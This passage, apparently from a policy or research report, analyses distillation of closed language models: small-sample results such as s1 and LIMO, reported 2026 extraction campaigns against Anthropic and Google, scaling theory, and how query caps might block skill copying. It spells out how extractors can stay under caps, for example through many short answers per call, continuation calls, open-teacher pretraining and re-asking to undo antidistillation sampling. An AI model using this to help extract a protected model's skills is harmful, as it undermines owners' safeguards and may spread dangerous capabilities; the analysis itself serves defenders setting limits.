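Qwen2.5-32B cannot have been trained on the AIME 2025 problems, because the contest took place in February 2025 and NovaSky had already used the model as a student in January. The s1.1 student with 32 billion weights scored 50.0% on that contest. The one with 7 billion weights scored 21.0% in the re-test, up from 7.3%, a larger gain than on the possibly contaminated 2024 paper. LIMO's student improved from 27.3% to 84.2% on problems from a 2024 Chinese high-school league, which Ye and colleagues had chosen partly because they were recent. Some contest problems resemble older ones, so no test fully rules out memorization, but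 memorized answers can't explain most of these students' gains from traces.

The single-problem result is more exposed. Its largest gain was on MATH-500, with a Qwen2.5 student, and it nearly disappeared on Llama.

### The case that fine-tuning adds real ability

Some researchers reject the idea that fine-tuning only brings out abilities the model already had. Their best evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training had only made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, the untrained student should catch up as k rises, because it gets more chances to solve them.

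Hochlehnert and colleagues measured this for the 7-billion-weight s1.1, the student with only 1,000 traces. The table shows its lead over the untrained model. (The one-attempt figures come out a point or two lower than in the main re-tests.)

| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024 (points) | AIME 2025 (points) | AMC 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.7 | +11.9 | +5.8 |
| 5 | +10.9 | +10.5 | +9.6 |
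| 10 | +13.5 | +10.4 | +9.7 |

The lead grew on two tests and shrank slightly on the third. Within ten attempts, the trained student solved problems the untrained one did not. Yu and colleagues cite two other studies that found fine-tuning enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. They also cite a third, in which models trained on traces combined simple skills to solve harder problems they had not seen.

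This does not contradict the finding that an untrained student needs 2 to 16 attempts to match one attempt by a trained one. That comparison gave the trained student only one attempt, so it couldn't show how much better that student would do with more. Ten attempts at each of 30 problems are also too few to settle the question. A problem that the untrained student solves once in 500 tries would count as new ability here, even though the student must already have had the knowledge to solve it.

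The sample-size curves are also hard to explain by elicitation alone. If 1,000 traces had elicited everything the 7-billion-weight student knew, it should not have kept improving up to a million. Most plausibly, training both elicits existing knowledge and teaches something new. Working at length, noticing mistakes and going back is a new habit that a student with good pretraining can pick up from a few hundred coherent traces. The habit then lets the student use knowledge it didn't use in short answers. Further gains on hard problems take far more data, and some of them probably are new ability.

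### Which small numbers hold up

The best-supported result is that 500 to 1,000 traces can greatly improve a student like Qwen2.5-32B in competition mathematics. Several teams found this independently, the gains on MATH-500 are many times larger than the error, and the student also did well on a contest held after its pretraining. The exact AIME scores are much less certain than the fact that the student improved.

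A 7-billion-weight model from the same family makes real but modest gains from 1,000 traces, and it needs hundreds of thousands to come close to the larger student. At 3 billion weights or fewer, a few thousand long traces may help less than short solutions. Small sets of examples also fail for students of any size with weaker mathematical pretraining, as the older Qwen model showed. The single-problem and ten-example results involved little or no teaching, so they are best read as signs of how much a particular student already knew.

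Since a safe cap depends on the student, an owner could test the strongest open models by giving them many attempts at problems that require the protected skill. If the models occasionally succeed, a few hundred of the teacher's traces may be enough to make them solve such problems reliably.

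## Volumes recorded in real distillation campaigns

The distillation campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 were far larger than any of these experiments. The s1.1 project needed about 1,000 calls to retrain its student with a new teacher. The smallest reported campaign used at least a hundred times as many, and the largest more than a hundred thousand times as many. Nobody has shown that the companies behind these campaigns needed that many calls. If they did, even a loose cap would protect an owner well.

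### What providers and governments reported

Most of the figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), adds campaigns by Alibaba, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Xiaomi, and gives much higher numbers for Moonshot and DeepSeek than in February. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US policy group SCSP, includes a figure for Alibaba that Anthropic gave in June. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign against Google's Gemini models and names no company. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gives only a rough total for six companies.

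| Company | Period | Skills sought | Volume | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | before late February 2026 | reasoning, grading answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions | over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | before late February 2026 | agent skills, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic, February |
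| MiniMax | before late February 2026 | agentic coding, tool use | over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic, February |
| Not named | before mid-February 2026 | reasoning in languages other than English | over 100,000 prompts | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | over 28.8 million exchanges | Anthropic, June, cited by SCSP |
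| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level code for AI chips, long tasks | over 151 million exchanges | Anthropic, September |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | reasoning | over 23 million exchanges | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | reasoning | over 12.1 million exchanges | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | reasoning | over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic, September |
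| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | coding and conversation | over 400,000 exchanges | Anthropic, September |
| Six companies together | since late 2024 | reasoning, mathematics, coding, agent skills, legal work, writing and others | billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | NSA, CISA and FBI |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, more than twice the number of examples in the OpenThoughts dataset. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, slightly more than the 800,000 samples it had used to distill R1.

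The two Alibaba figures cover periods that overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The later figure is higher by more than 120 million exchanges. Either most of the traffic came after June 5, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic it had missed.

SCSP cautions that the company figures are allegations by the provider, have not been independently verified, and are lower bounds for periods of different lengths. Anthropic says it is highly confident that it matched each campaign to the right company, but it found that some accounts it linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The split between companies may therefore be less exact than the totals.

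In their advisory, the government agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both came out after mid-2025, and R1 dates from January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the list can't be right as written.

### Why these volumes are not minimum sample sizes

Many of the exchanges had purposes other than collecting answers to train on. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. If it forwarded requests at that rate throughout its campaign, they would make up about 2.8 million of its 23 million exchanges, or 12%, but Anthropic doesn't report how long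 the practice lasted.

Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, which used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected. Zhipu also had Claude grade other models' answers, filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi used Claude to judge answers and to rebuild the programming environments in which its users had been working. Alibaba used it to help with research on model architecture and with training software. In February, Anthropic had already noted that some campaigns aimed to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, where Claude's answers may never enter the training set.

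For agent skills, an exchange also isn't the same as a training example, because one attempt at a task can take many exchanges. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, but it is presumably a single call to the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 29 steps per resolved software issue. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to about 450,000 attempts, which is still 25 times as many as SWE-smith's team made.

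The companies also wanted broad ability, which takes more data than one narrow skill. The advisory's list for DeepSeek alone includes legal work, question answering, coaching, creative writing and agent functions. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic reports how many exchanges went to each skill, so the total for a campaign like that can't be divided among them.

One campaign had a narrow target. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu set out to copy leading US models' cybersecurity skills, mainly from another company's model, with Claude as a grader. Anthropic gives no volume for this campaign, although this is the kind of case for which a model's owner would most want one.

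The companies had little reason to limit how many outputs they collected, and none of them has published results showing how a student model's performance varies with the amount of Claude data used to train it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Its 13 million exchanges therefore came from at least two teacher models, and some of the data from the older one may have lost its value before MiniMax could use it.

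### Anthropic's finding about smaller volumes

Anthropic has run its own distillation experiments. It writes in its September report that distillation can significantly improve agent skills, coding, data analysis and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It didn't disclose the number of exchanges, the student model or the size of the gains.

Anthropic's wording leaves a wide range. Among the campaigns with a figure in that report, the smallest is Xiaomi's, at 400,000 exchanges, and the largest is Alibaba's, at 151 million. Even if Anthropic means fewer than 400,000, published experiments had already used far fewer. SWE-smith got most of its gain in software repair from 500 trajectories. Anthropic, the one company that can test this freely with Claude, adds that small volumes also work with Claude as the teacher. An exact figure would help anyone setting a cap, but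 also anyone planning a campaign, which may be why Anthropic withheld it.

Anthropic also reports, more importantly for narrow skills, that a model distilled from a frontier model can help someone reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic explains that the student picks up general reasoning, which improves its work in other fields. This fits the elicitation account, since a student that already knows some biology from pretraining could apply better reasoning to it. If the finding holds and an owner limits only questions about a sensitive subject, distillers could get around the limit by asking about other subjects. Anthropic published no figures for this result either, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is.

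### What the accused companies and their defenders reply

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the June accusation. That article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who credits Chinese progress to lawful data and better algorithms. Anthropic later accused SenseTime too. These replies mostly concern whether distillation is legitimate and don't dispute particular volumes.

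In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. The most specific reply came from a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Nobody can pretrain a frontier model in two weeks, but fine-tuning is much quicker (Sky-T1's took 19 hours, on a far smaller model), so the dates don't rule out a late round of training on Fable's answers.

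They do make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3. Anthropic also describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, and the only attempt to distill Fable that it recounts was by Zhipu, which gave up. Xian's argument does not affect the claim that Moonshot trained on Opus, since Anthropic says the Opus traffic began in May.

### How much the data contributed

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because a large number of calls shows that a company found the teacher useful but doesn't measure how much the student learned.

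Lambert published the first detailed outside estimate a day after Anthropic's February announcement, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could meaningfully improve a model's later training, since the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped build, had 20 billion. He still did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' results, because much of a modern model's ability comes from reinforcement learning at scale, in which the student has to generate its own attempts.

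The token estimate depends heavily on what counts as an exchange. In SWE-Gym's trajectories, each call added roughly 1,000 tokens of new text. If the exchanges in Moonshot's and MiniMax's campaigns were mostly agent steps of that size, the 16.4 million exchanges would contain about 16 billion tokens, a tenth of Lambert's lower figure. Each agent call also resends the conversation so far, so a provider's token count could be far higher than the amount of text a student model can learn from.

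Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much computing such data saves. It estimates that MiniMax collected perhaps 100 billion tokens, compared with about 4 billion in the dataset that DeepSeek used to distill R1. The 100 billion figure relies on Lambert's assumption about exchange length, so it isn't an independent measurement. Epoch AI infers from Olmo 3, OpenAI's smaller models and the models distilled from R1 that a company can reach similar broad ability with several times less computing. It describes this evidence as weak and doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so by this estimate distillation would only partly close the gap.

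Lambert became more skeptical after K3's release. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he estimates that fine-tuning sets contain around a million prompts and argues that distillation matters less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 or on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. If he is right about the size of fine-tuning sets, Alibaba made about 150 calls for every prompt in a typical set, further evidence that most calls did not become separate examples.

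In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give distillation more weight and consider it plausible that it has significantly influenced Chinese models. Opinions also differ on what would happen if the supply of teacher outputs stopped. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would be worst for independent companies because large technology firms have plenty of their own data.

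SCSP notes that public test scores cannot separate a company's own advances from distilled ones. It reports that, on an index combining more than 50 tests, the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025, although the agencies date the campaigns from late 2024. This is some evidence against the idea that distillation was the core of Chinese progress, but the gap might have widened more without it.

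Examining models' writing can sometimes identify their teacher. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical patterns in models' answers and correctly traced twelve models to R1, even though other developers had trained them further after distillation. They tested models whose teacher was publicly known, not the accused companies' recent models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that R1 itself learned from OpenAI's o1 or from QwQ-32B-Preview. Its test assumes one teacher and one final round of fine-tuning, but real models may have had several of each. Neither method measures how much the student gained from its teacher. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's data, which only the accused companies could do for their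 own models.

The dispute is mainly about general ability, and the skeptics largely agree with Anthropic on narrow skills. Interconnects accepts that a modest amount of data from the leading model can greatly improve a company's model in an area where the company has no training process of its own. Epoch AI expects much bigger savings when a company wants only specific capabilities.

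## What theory and arithmetic say about a query cap

An owner can't work out where to set a cap from the volumes of the real campaigns, because the companies behind them had little reason to limit their queries. Two theories of distillation address related questions, but neither gives a minimum number of teacher outputs that a pretrained language model needs to learn a skill. If such a minimum were proven, the owner could set the cap just below it.

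### A scaling law for students trained from scratch

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of text. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on ordinary web text to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

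Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and teacher's losses, $N_S$ is the number of weights in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor $g$ depends on how strong the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve without a teacher. The other letters are constants the team estimated from its runs.

The formula includes the amount of data, $D_S$, through a power law, so the student's loss falls smoothly as $D_S$ grows, and each extra token helps less than the one before. There is no threshold below which the student learns nothing. The formula also allows for a "capacity gap", in which improving the teacher past a certain point makes the student worse because the teacher becomes harder to imitate. This may partly explain why students learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on some tests.

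The formula doesn't apply to a project like s1. The students used to derive it started with random weights and learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, while s1's student had already been through pretraining and saw only text. Even the smallest runs behind the formula used hundreds of times as much text as the 4.7 million tokens in s1's training set. A model trained from scratch on that little text would be useless, but s1's training set raised its student's AIME score by 23 points. The formula has no term for what the student already knows, which a law for fine-tuning would need.

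### A theorem about samples

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves a result that looks much more like a cap. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of inputs on which the student may disagree with the teacher, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance that distillation fails to achieve this. If some student can imitate the teacher as closely as anyone likes, the number of sampled inputs that is enough is

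$$n = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon} \right\rceil$$

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, $n$ is 60, and with both at 1% it is 461. The size of the models doesn't affect $n$. The proof puts the possible inputs in order and picks a student that agrees with the teacher up to some point past the last sampled input, so the student can be wrong only on inputs after that point. If those inputs made up more than a share $\epsilon$ of the questions people ask, the chance that all $n$ samples missed them would be less than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $\delta$.

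These numbers are only coincidentally close to the few hundred traces that were enough for LIMO. The theorem assumes that the person distilling already has the teacher's weights and can compute its answer to any question, so the samples only show which questions tend to come up. Boix-Adserà shows that no samples are needed when the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a language model with a limited context window. Someone who queries a closed model has plenty of questions but can get only a limited number of answers.

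The theorem also assumes that the student can match the teacher, but a small student can usually only come as close as its size allows. For that case, Boix-Adserà constructs examples with $2m$ possible inputs that require at least $m/(20{,}000\,\epsilon^2)$ samples. At $\epsilon$ = 1%, this is $m/2$, or a quarter of all the inputs. Depending on the models, distillation can require no samples at all, or, if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no finite number may be enough.

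Le and colleagues analyze training under a limited budget of calls to explain why their BRIDGE method trains an assistant first. They assume that the error due to having too few answers shrinks in proportion to $B^{-\alpha}$, where $B$ is the number of calls. They don't estimate $\alpha$ or the constant of proportionality, so the analysis gives a reason to expect diminishing returns but no number for a cap.

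No minimum number of teacher outputs above zero applies to every pretrained student, since some already have the skill. But for facts a student can't guess, we can calculate a lower limit. A table of 10,000 random four-digit numbers contains 10,000 × log₂ 10,000, or about 133,000 bits. If the teacher chooses among 152,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17.2 bits, and a 1,000-token answer carries at most 17,200. No training method could therefore copy the table from fewer than eight such answers. In practice, each number would take around five tokens, so the whole table would take about 50 answers. A query cap therefore protects secrets of this kind only if there are a great many of them.

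### Hiding probabilities doesn't replace a cap on text

Some providers return the teacher's scores for the most likely next tokens along with its text. In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether hiding the remaining scores is enough to protect the teacher. Their teacher was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, fine-tuned on GSM8K's training questions, which raised its score on the GSM8K test from 4.0% to 44.6%. The students started from the same model without that fine-tuning.

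The team first worked out how closely the 20 highest scores determine the teacher's full distribution. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), two distributions that both fit the visible scores could be 0.91 apart on average, or 0.18 if the provider returns probabilities instead of raw scores. The team then measured how much of the teacher's 40.6-point gain each student recovered.

| What the student learned from | GSM8K (%) | Share of the teacher's gain (%) |
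|---|---|---|
| The 20 most likely tokens, on GSM8K questions | 8.8 | 12 |
| All probabilities, on GSM8K questions | 26.9 | 56 |
| Text of 2,000 worked answers | 43.0 | 96 |

The student trained on text did best because only it saw the teacher work through problems. The other two got the teacher's probabilities for tokens in the questions. In a similar experiment on programming, students given limited and full probabilities recovered 46% and 44% of the gain, while the student given text recovered all of it.

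The teacher and student were almost the same model, which probably made distillation easier. Nie and colleagues say that transfer between different families and sizes is still an open question. The 2,000 answers are also only an upper limit on what this student needed. Still, hiding probabilities protects very little if the owner leaves text output unlimited.

### From kept examples to calls

Without a theoretical minimum, an owner has to start from what experiments have achieved and convert kept examples into calls. If the training set has $N$ kept examples, each call yields $m$ examples on average before filtering, and a share $r$ survives the filters, then

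$$\text{calls} = \frac{N}{m \times r}$$

For Alpaca, $N$ is 52,000 and $m$ is at most 16, so Taori and colleagues needed at least 52,000 / 16 = 3,250 calls. Their budget covered about 12,500 calls, so $r$ was probably at least 26%.

For s1, $N$ is 1,000 and $m$ is 1, so the number of calls depends only on $r$. The team kept 1.7% of its answers, which gives 59,000 calls. Someone who reuses its question list can keep nearly all of the answers. Gemini's API returned errors on about 8% of the original questions, so at the same rate, 1,000 usable answers would take around 1,090 calls.

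For agents, $m$ is less than one. In Lù and Reddy's web study, an attempt took about 7.7 calls, so each call yielded about 0.13 of a trajectory, and 77% of the attempts were kept. Collecting the 2,322 kept trajectories would therefore take 2,322 / (0.13 × 0.77), or about 23,000 calls, not counting those that built and judged the tasks.

The share of attempts kept is partly the developer's choice. Yang and colleagues trained only on attempts that solved the task, while one experiment in *SWE-Dev* (2025) kept any attempt that finished, without checking whether it succeeded. Accuracy in that experiment rose to 22.8% with 16,639 trajectories. Keeping failures saves teacher calls, but it may teach the student worse behavior, as it seems to have done in the web study.

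### The same cases in tokens

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a comparison of instruction datasets, gives Alpaca's average lengths as 27.8 tokens for a prompt and 64.6 for an answer. The teacher wrote both, so the kept examples contain about 4.8 million teacher tokens. If only 26% of its output was kept, the teacher wrote about 18 million tokens in total.

The figures for agents are rougher. Gemini's reasoning before each web action is perhaps 250 tokens long, and the roughly 1,000 tokens that each SWE-Gym call added include some tool output.

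| Project | Teacher calls | Teacher output (million tokens) | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, with the question list in hand | about 1,090 | about 5 | about 4,700 |
| Alpaca | 3,250 to 12,500 | 5 to 18 | about 1,500 |
| Web agent | about 23,000 | about 6 | about 250 |
| s1, as the team ran it | about 59,000 | about 210 | about 3,600 |
| SWE-Gym | about 115,000 | under 115 | under 1,000 |

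Which projects a cap would stop depends on whether it counts calls or tokens. A cap of 100,000 calls would have stopped SWE-Gym but not s1, and a cap of 150 million tokens would have done the reverse. The web agent needed about 20 times as many calls as the version of s1 that used less teacher output, but only slightly more text.

Le and colleagues prefer to count calls because providers often set rate limits by request, choosing which questions to send is simpler when each counts equally, and token counts vary with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Those are good reasons for a researcher designing an experiment. But as Alpaca showed, a user can ask for many short answers in one call, so an owner who caps calls would also need to limit the length of each response.

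A limit on output length can also weaken distillation. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut their training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which shortened 74% of them, the student's score fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, from 91.0% to 90.0% on MATH-500, and from 53.0% to 52.5% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME drop is only six questions, but a larger drop there makes sense because hard problems need longer traces. A user could try to get around the limit by asking the teacher to continue in a second call.

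A token cap would also protect some subjects better than others. In s1's training set, geometry examples average about 5,100 tokens and biology examples about 2,900, so the same cap allows nearly twice as many examples in biology. This is a drawback for an owner who worries more about biology than geometry.

The cap should count only the teacher's output, because agents resend so much old text. An attempt with 19 calls that each add 1,000 tokens resends about 171,000 tokens of old text to get 19,000 new ones. Counting both would make such an attempt look ten times as large, whether an honest researcher or a distiller ran it.

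### What it means to block a skill

Whether a cap "works" depends on how much improvement the owner is willing to accept. A cap blocks a skill for a given student if no recipe that stays within it raises the student's score by as much as a stated number of points, the ceiling. If $S_0$ is the student's score before training and $S(C)$ is the best score that any recipe can reach with $C$ calls, the cap blocks the skill when

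$$S(C) - S_0 < \text{ceiling}$$

Nobody knows $S(C)$, but each successful experiment gives a number that a blocking cap must stay below.

| Student | Skill | Ceiling (points) | The cap must be below (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 35.0 | about 500 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | about 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 19.0 | about 12,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 39.3 | about 100,000 |
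| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 54.0 | about 1.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Classifying central-bank statements | 15.5 | about 100 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Summarizing court opinions | 8.9 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Web tasks (WebArena) | 6.0 | about 7,000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Web tasks (WebArena) | 10.5 | about 23,000 |

The query cap needed to keep the gain on AIME below 50 points depends heavily on the student. It would have to be under 1,000 calls for the 32-billion-weight student, while the best-measured recipe for the 7-billion-weight student needs several hundred thousand calls to gain that much. An owner can't choose who does the distilling, so the cap has to be low enough for the strongest student available.

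The ceiling on the student's gain also affects the cap, though less. The smaller student gained 35 points on AIME as its training set grew from 12,000 examples to 1.2 million, or about 17.5 points for each tenfold increase. If the curve is roughly logarithmic in between, lowering the ceiling by five points cuts the cap roughly in half. An owner who would tolerate a 40-point gain can set a cap about four times as high as one who would tolerate only 30.

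Differences between skills are harder to interpret, because ten points on WebArena and ten points on AIME aren't equally worrying. The low numbers for court summaries and central-bank statements come from tasks where the student's input contains most of what it needs. The numbers for web tasks are high partly because each example takes several calls.

A better training recipe would lower any of these limits. People who pool their answers also have to share a single limit, so if 20 researchers at a facility were limited to 500 calls in total, an even split would give each only 25.

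### What open teachers already supply

The definition above measures the gain from the student's score before any training. This overstates what a cap can protect, because a developer can first train the student on answers from open models. All 1.2 million examples in the OpenThoughts dataset came from an open teacher, and a 7-billion-weight student trained on them scored 69.0% on AIME 2024. Switching from a closed teacher to an open one also improved s1. For competition mathematics at that level, even a ban on all queries to an owner's model would have protected nothing.

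A better baseline is the score the student can reach with open teachers alone. Suppose a student scores 30% before training and 80% after training on open data, and the closed teacher scores 90%. With a capped number of closed outputs, the student reaches 85%. The student has then gained five of the ten points that only the closed teacher could supply, and the cap has prevented it from gaining the other five. Measured from 30%, the student has closed 92% of the gap to the teacher (55 of 60 points), which makes the cap look like a failure even though 50 of those points were available from open data.

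Progress in open models therefore shrinks what a cap can protect. It probably also reduces the number of closed outputs needed to copy the rest, since a student that already reasons well has less to learn. An open model can also produce more training examples from the closed model's answers. BRIDGE's assistant turned about 100 calls to GPT-4 into labels for roughly 1,000 central-bank statements, or about ten training examples per call, though the very small students trained on them improved only modestly.

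The case for a query cap is strongest when a closed model has a skill that no open model can demonstrate, because every trace then has to come from the closed model. There is much less evidence about how many traces that would take, because most small-sample experiments tested skills that open models already had or soon acquired.

### Quotas in practice

Libon and colleagues list usage quotas and rate limits among the restrictions on a distiller's calls, but give no figures. No cap proposed in the work discussed here is based on a measured threshold, though a provider or a research-access program may have published one elsewhere. To measure one, someone would have to train the strongest open student on different amounts of the closed teacher's output, using several training recipes, and test it on the skill the owner wants to protect.

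Many quotas are set in dollars rather than calls. Le and colleagues put the price of a GPT-4 query at one to three cents. At that price, a $500 credit, roughly what Alpaca's data cost, buys 17,000 to 50,000 calls. To limit a user to 500 calls, the credit would have to be $5 to $15. Long reasoning traces can cost more per call, but a research credit large enough to be useful would probably still buy more than 1,000 of them.

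Ordinary research also uses a lot of calls. One run of MATH-500 takes 500 calls. DeepSeek's way of scoring AIME, with 64 attempts at each of 30 questions, takes 1,920. SWE-bench Verified takes about 14,500 at 29 steps per issue, the average for the issues Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved. A single run of MATH-500 would use up a cap of 500 calls, and a researcher who could take the transcripts home would have 500 mathematics traces. A facility could let researchers run such tests inside and take away only the scores, which would use none of the allowance for text that leaves.

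Libon and colleagues suggest basing the assumed number of calls on what a distiller could realistically afford or what a legitimate user would need. Their own experiment shows how the second approach can fail. They used 5,231 GSM8K questions to study antidistillation sampling, a defense that alters the teacher's wording so that students learn less from it. The altered answers are wrong more often, so an honest user has to ask some questions again, and a distiller can do the same. When the distiller made twice as many calls as there were questions and deleted repeated passages, students recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the defense's three mildest settings. An owner who combines altered answers with a cap must therefore choose between a cap loose enough to undo much of the defense and one so tight that honest users can't replace the wrong answers the defense causes.
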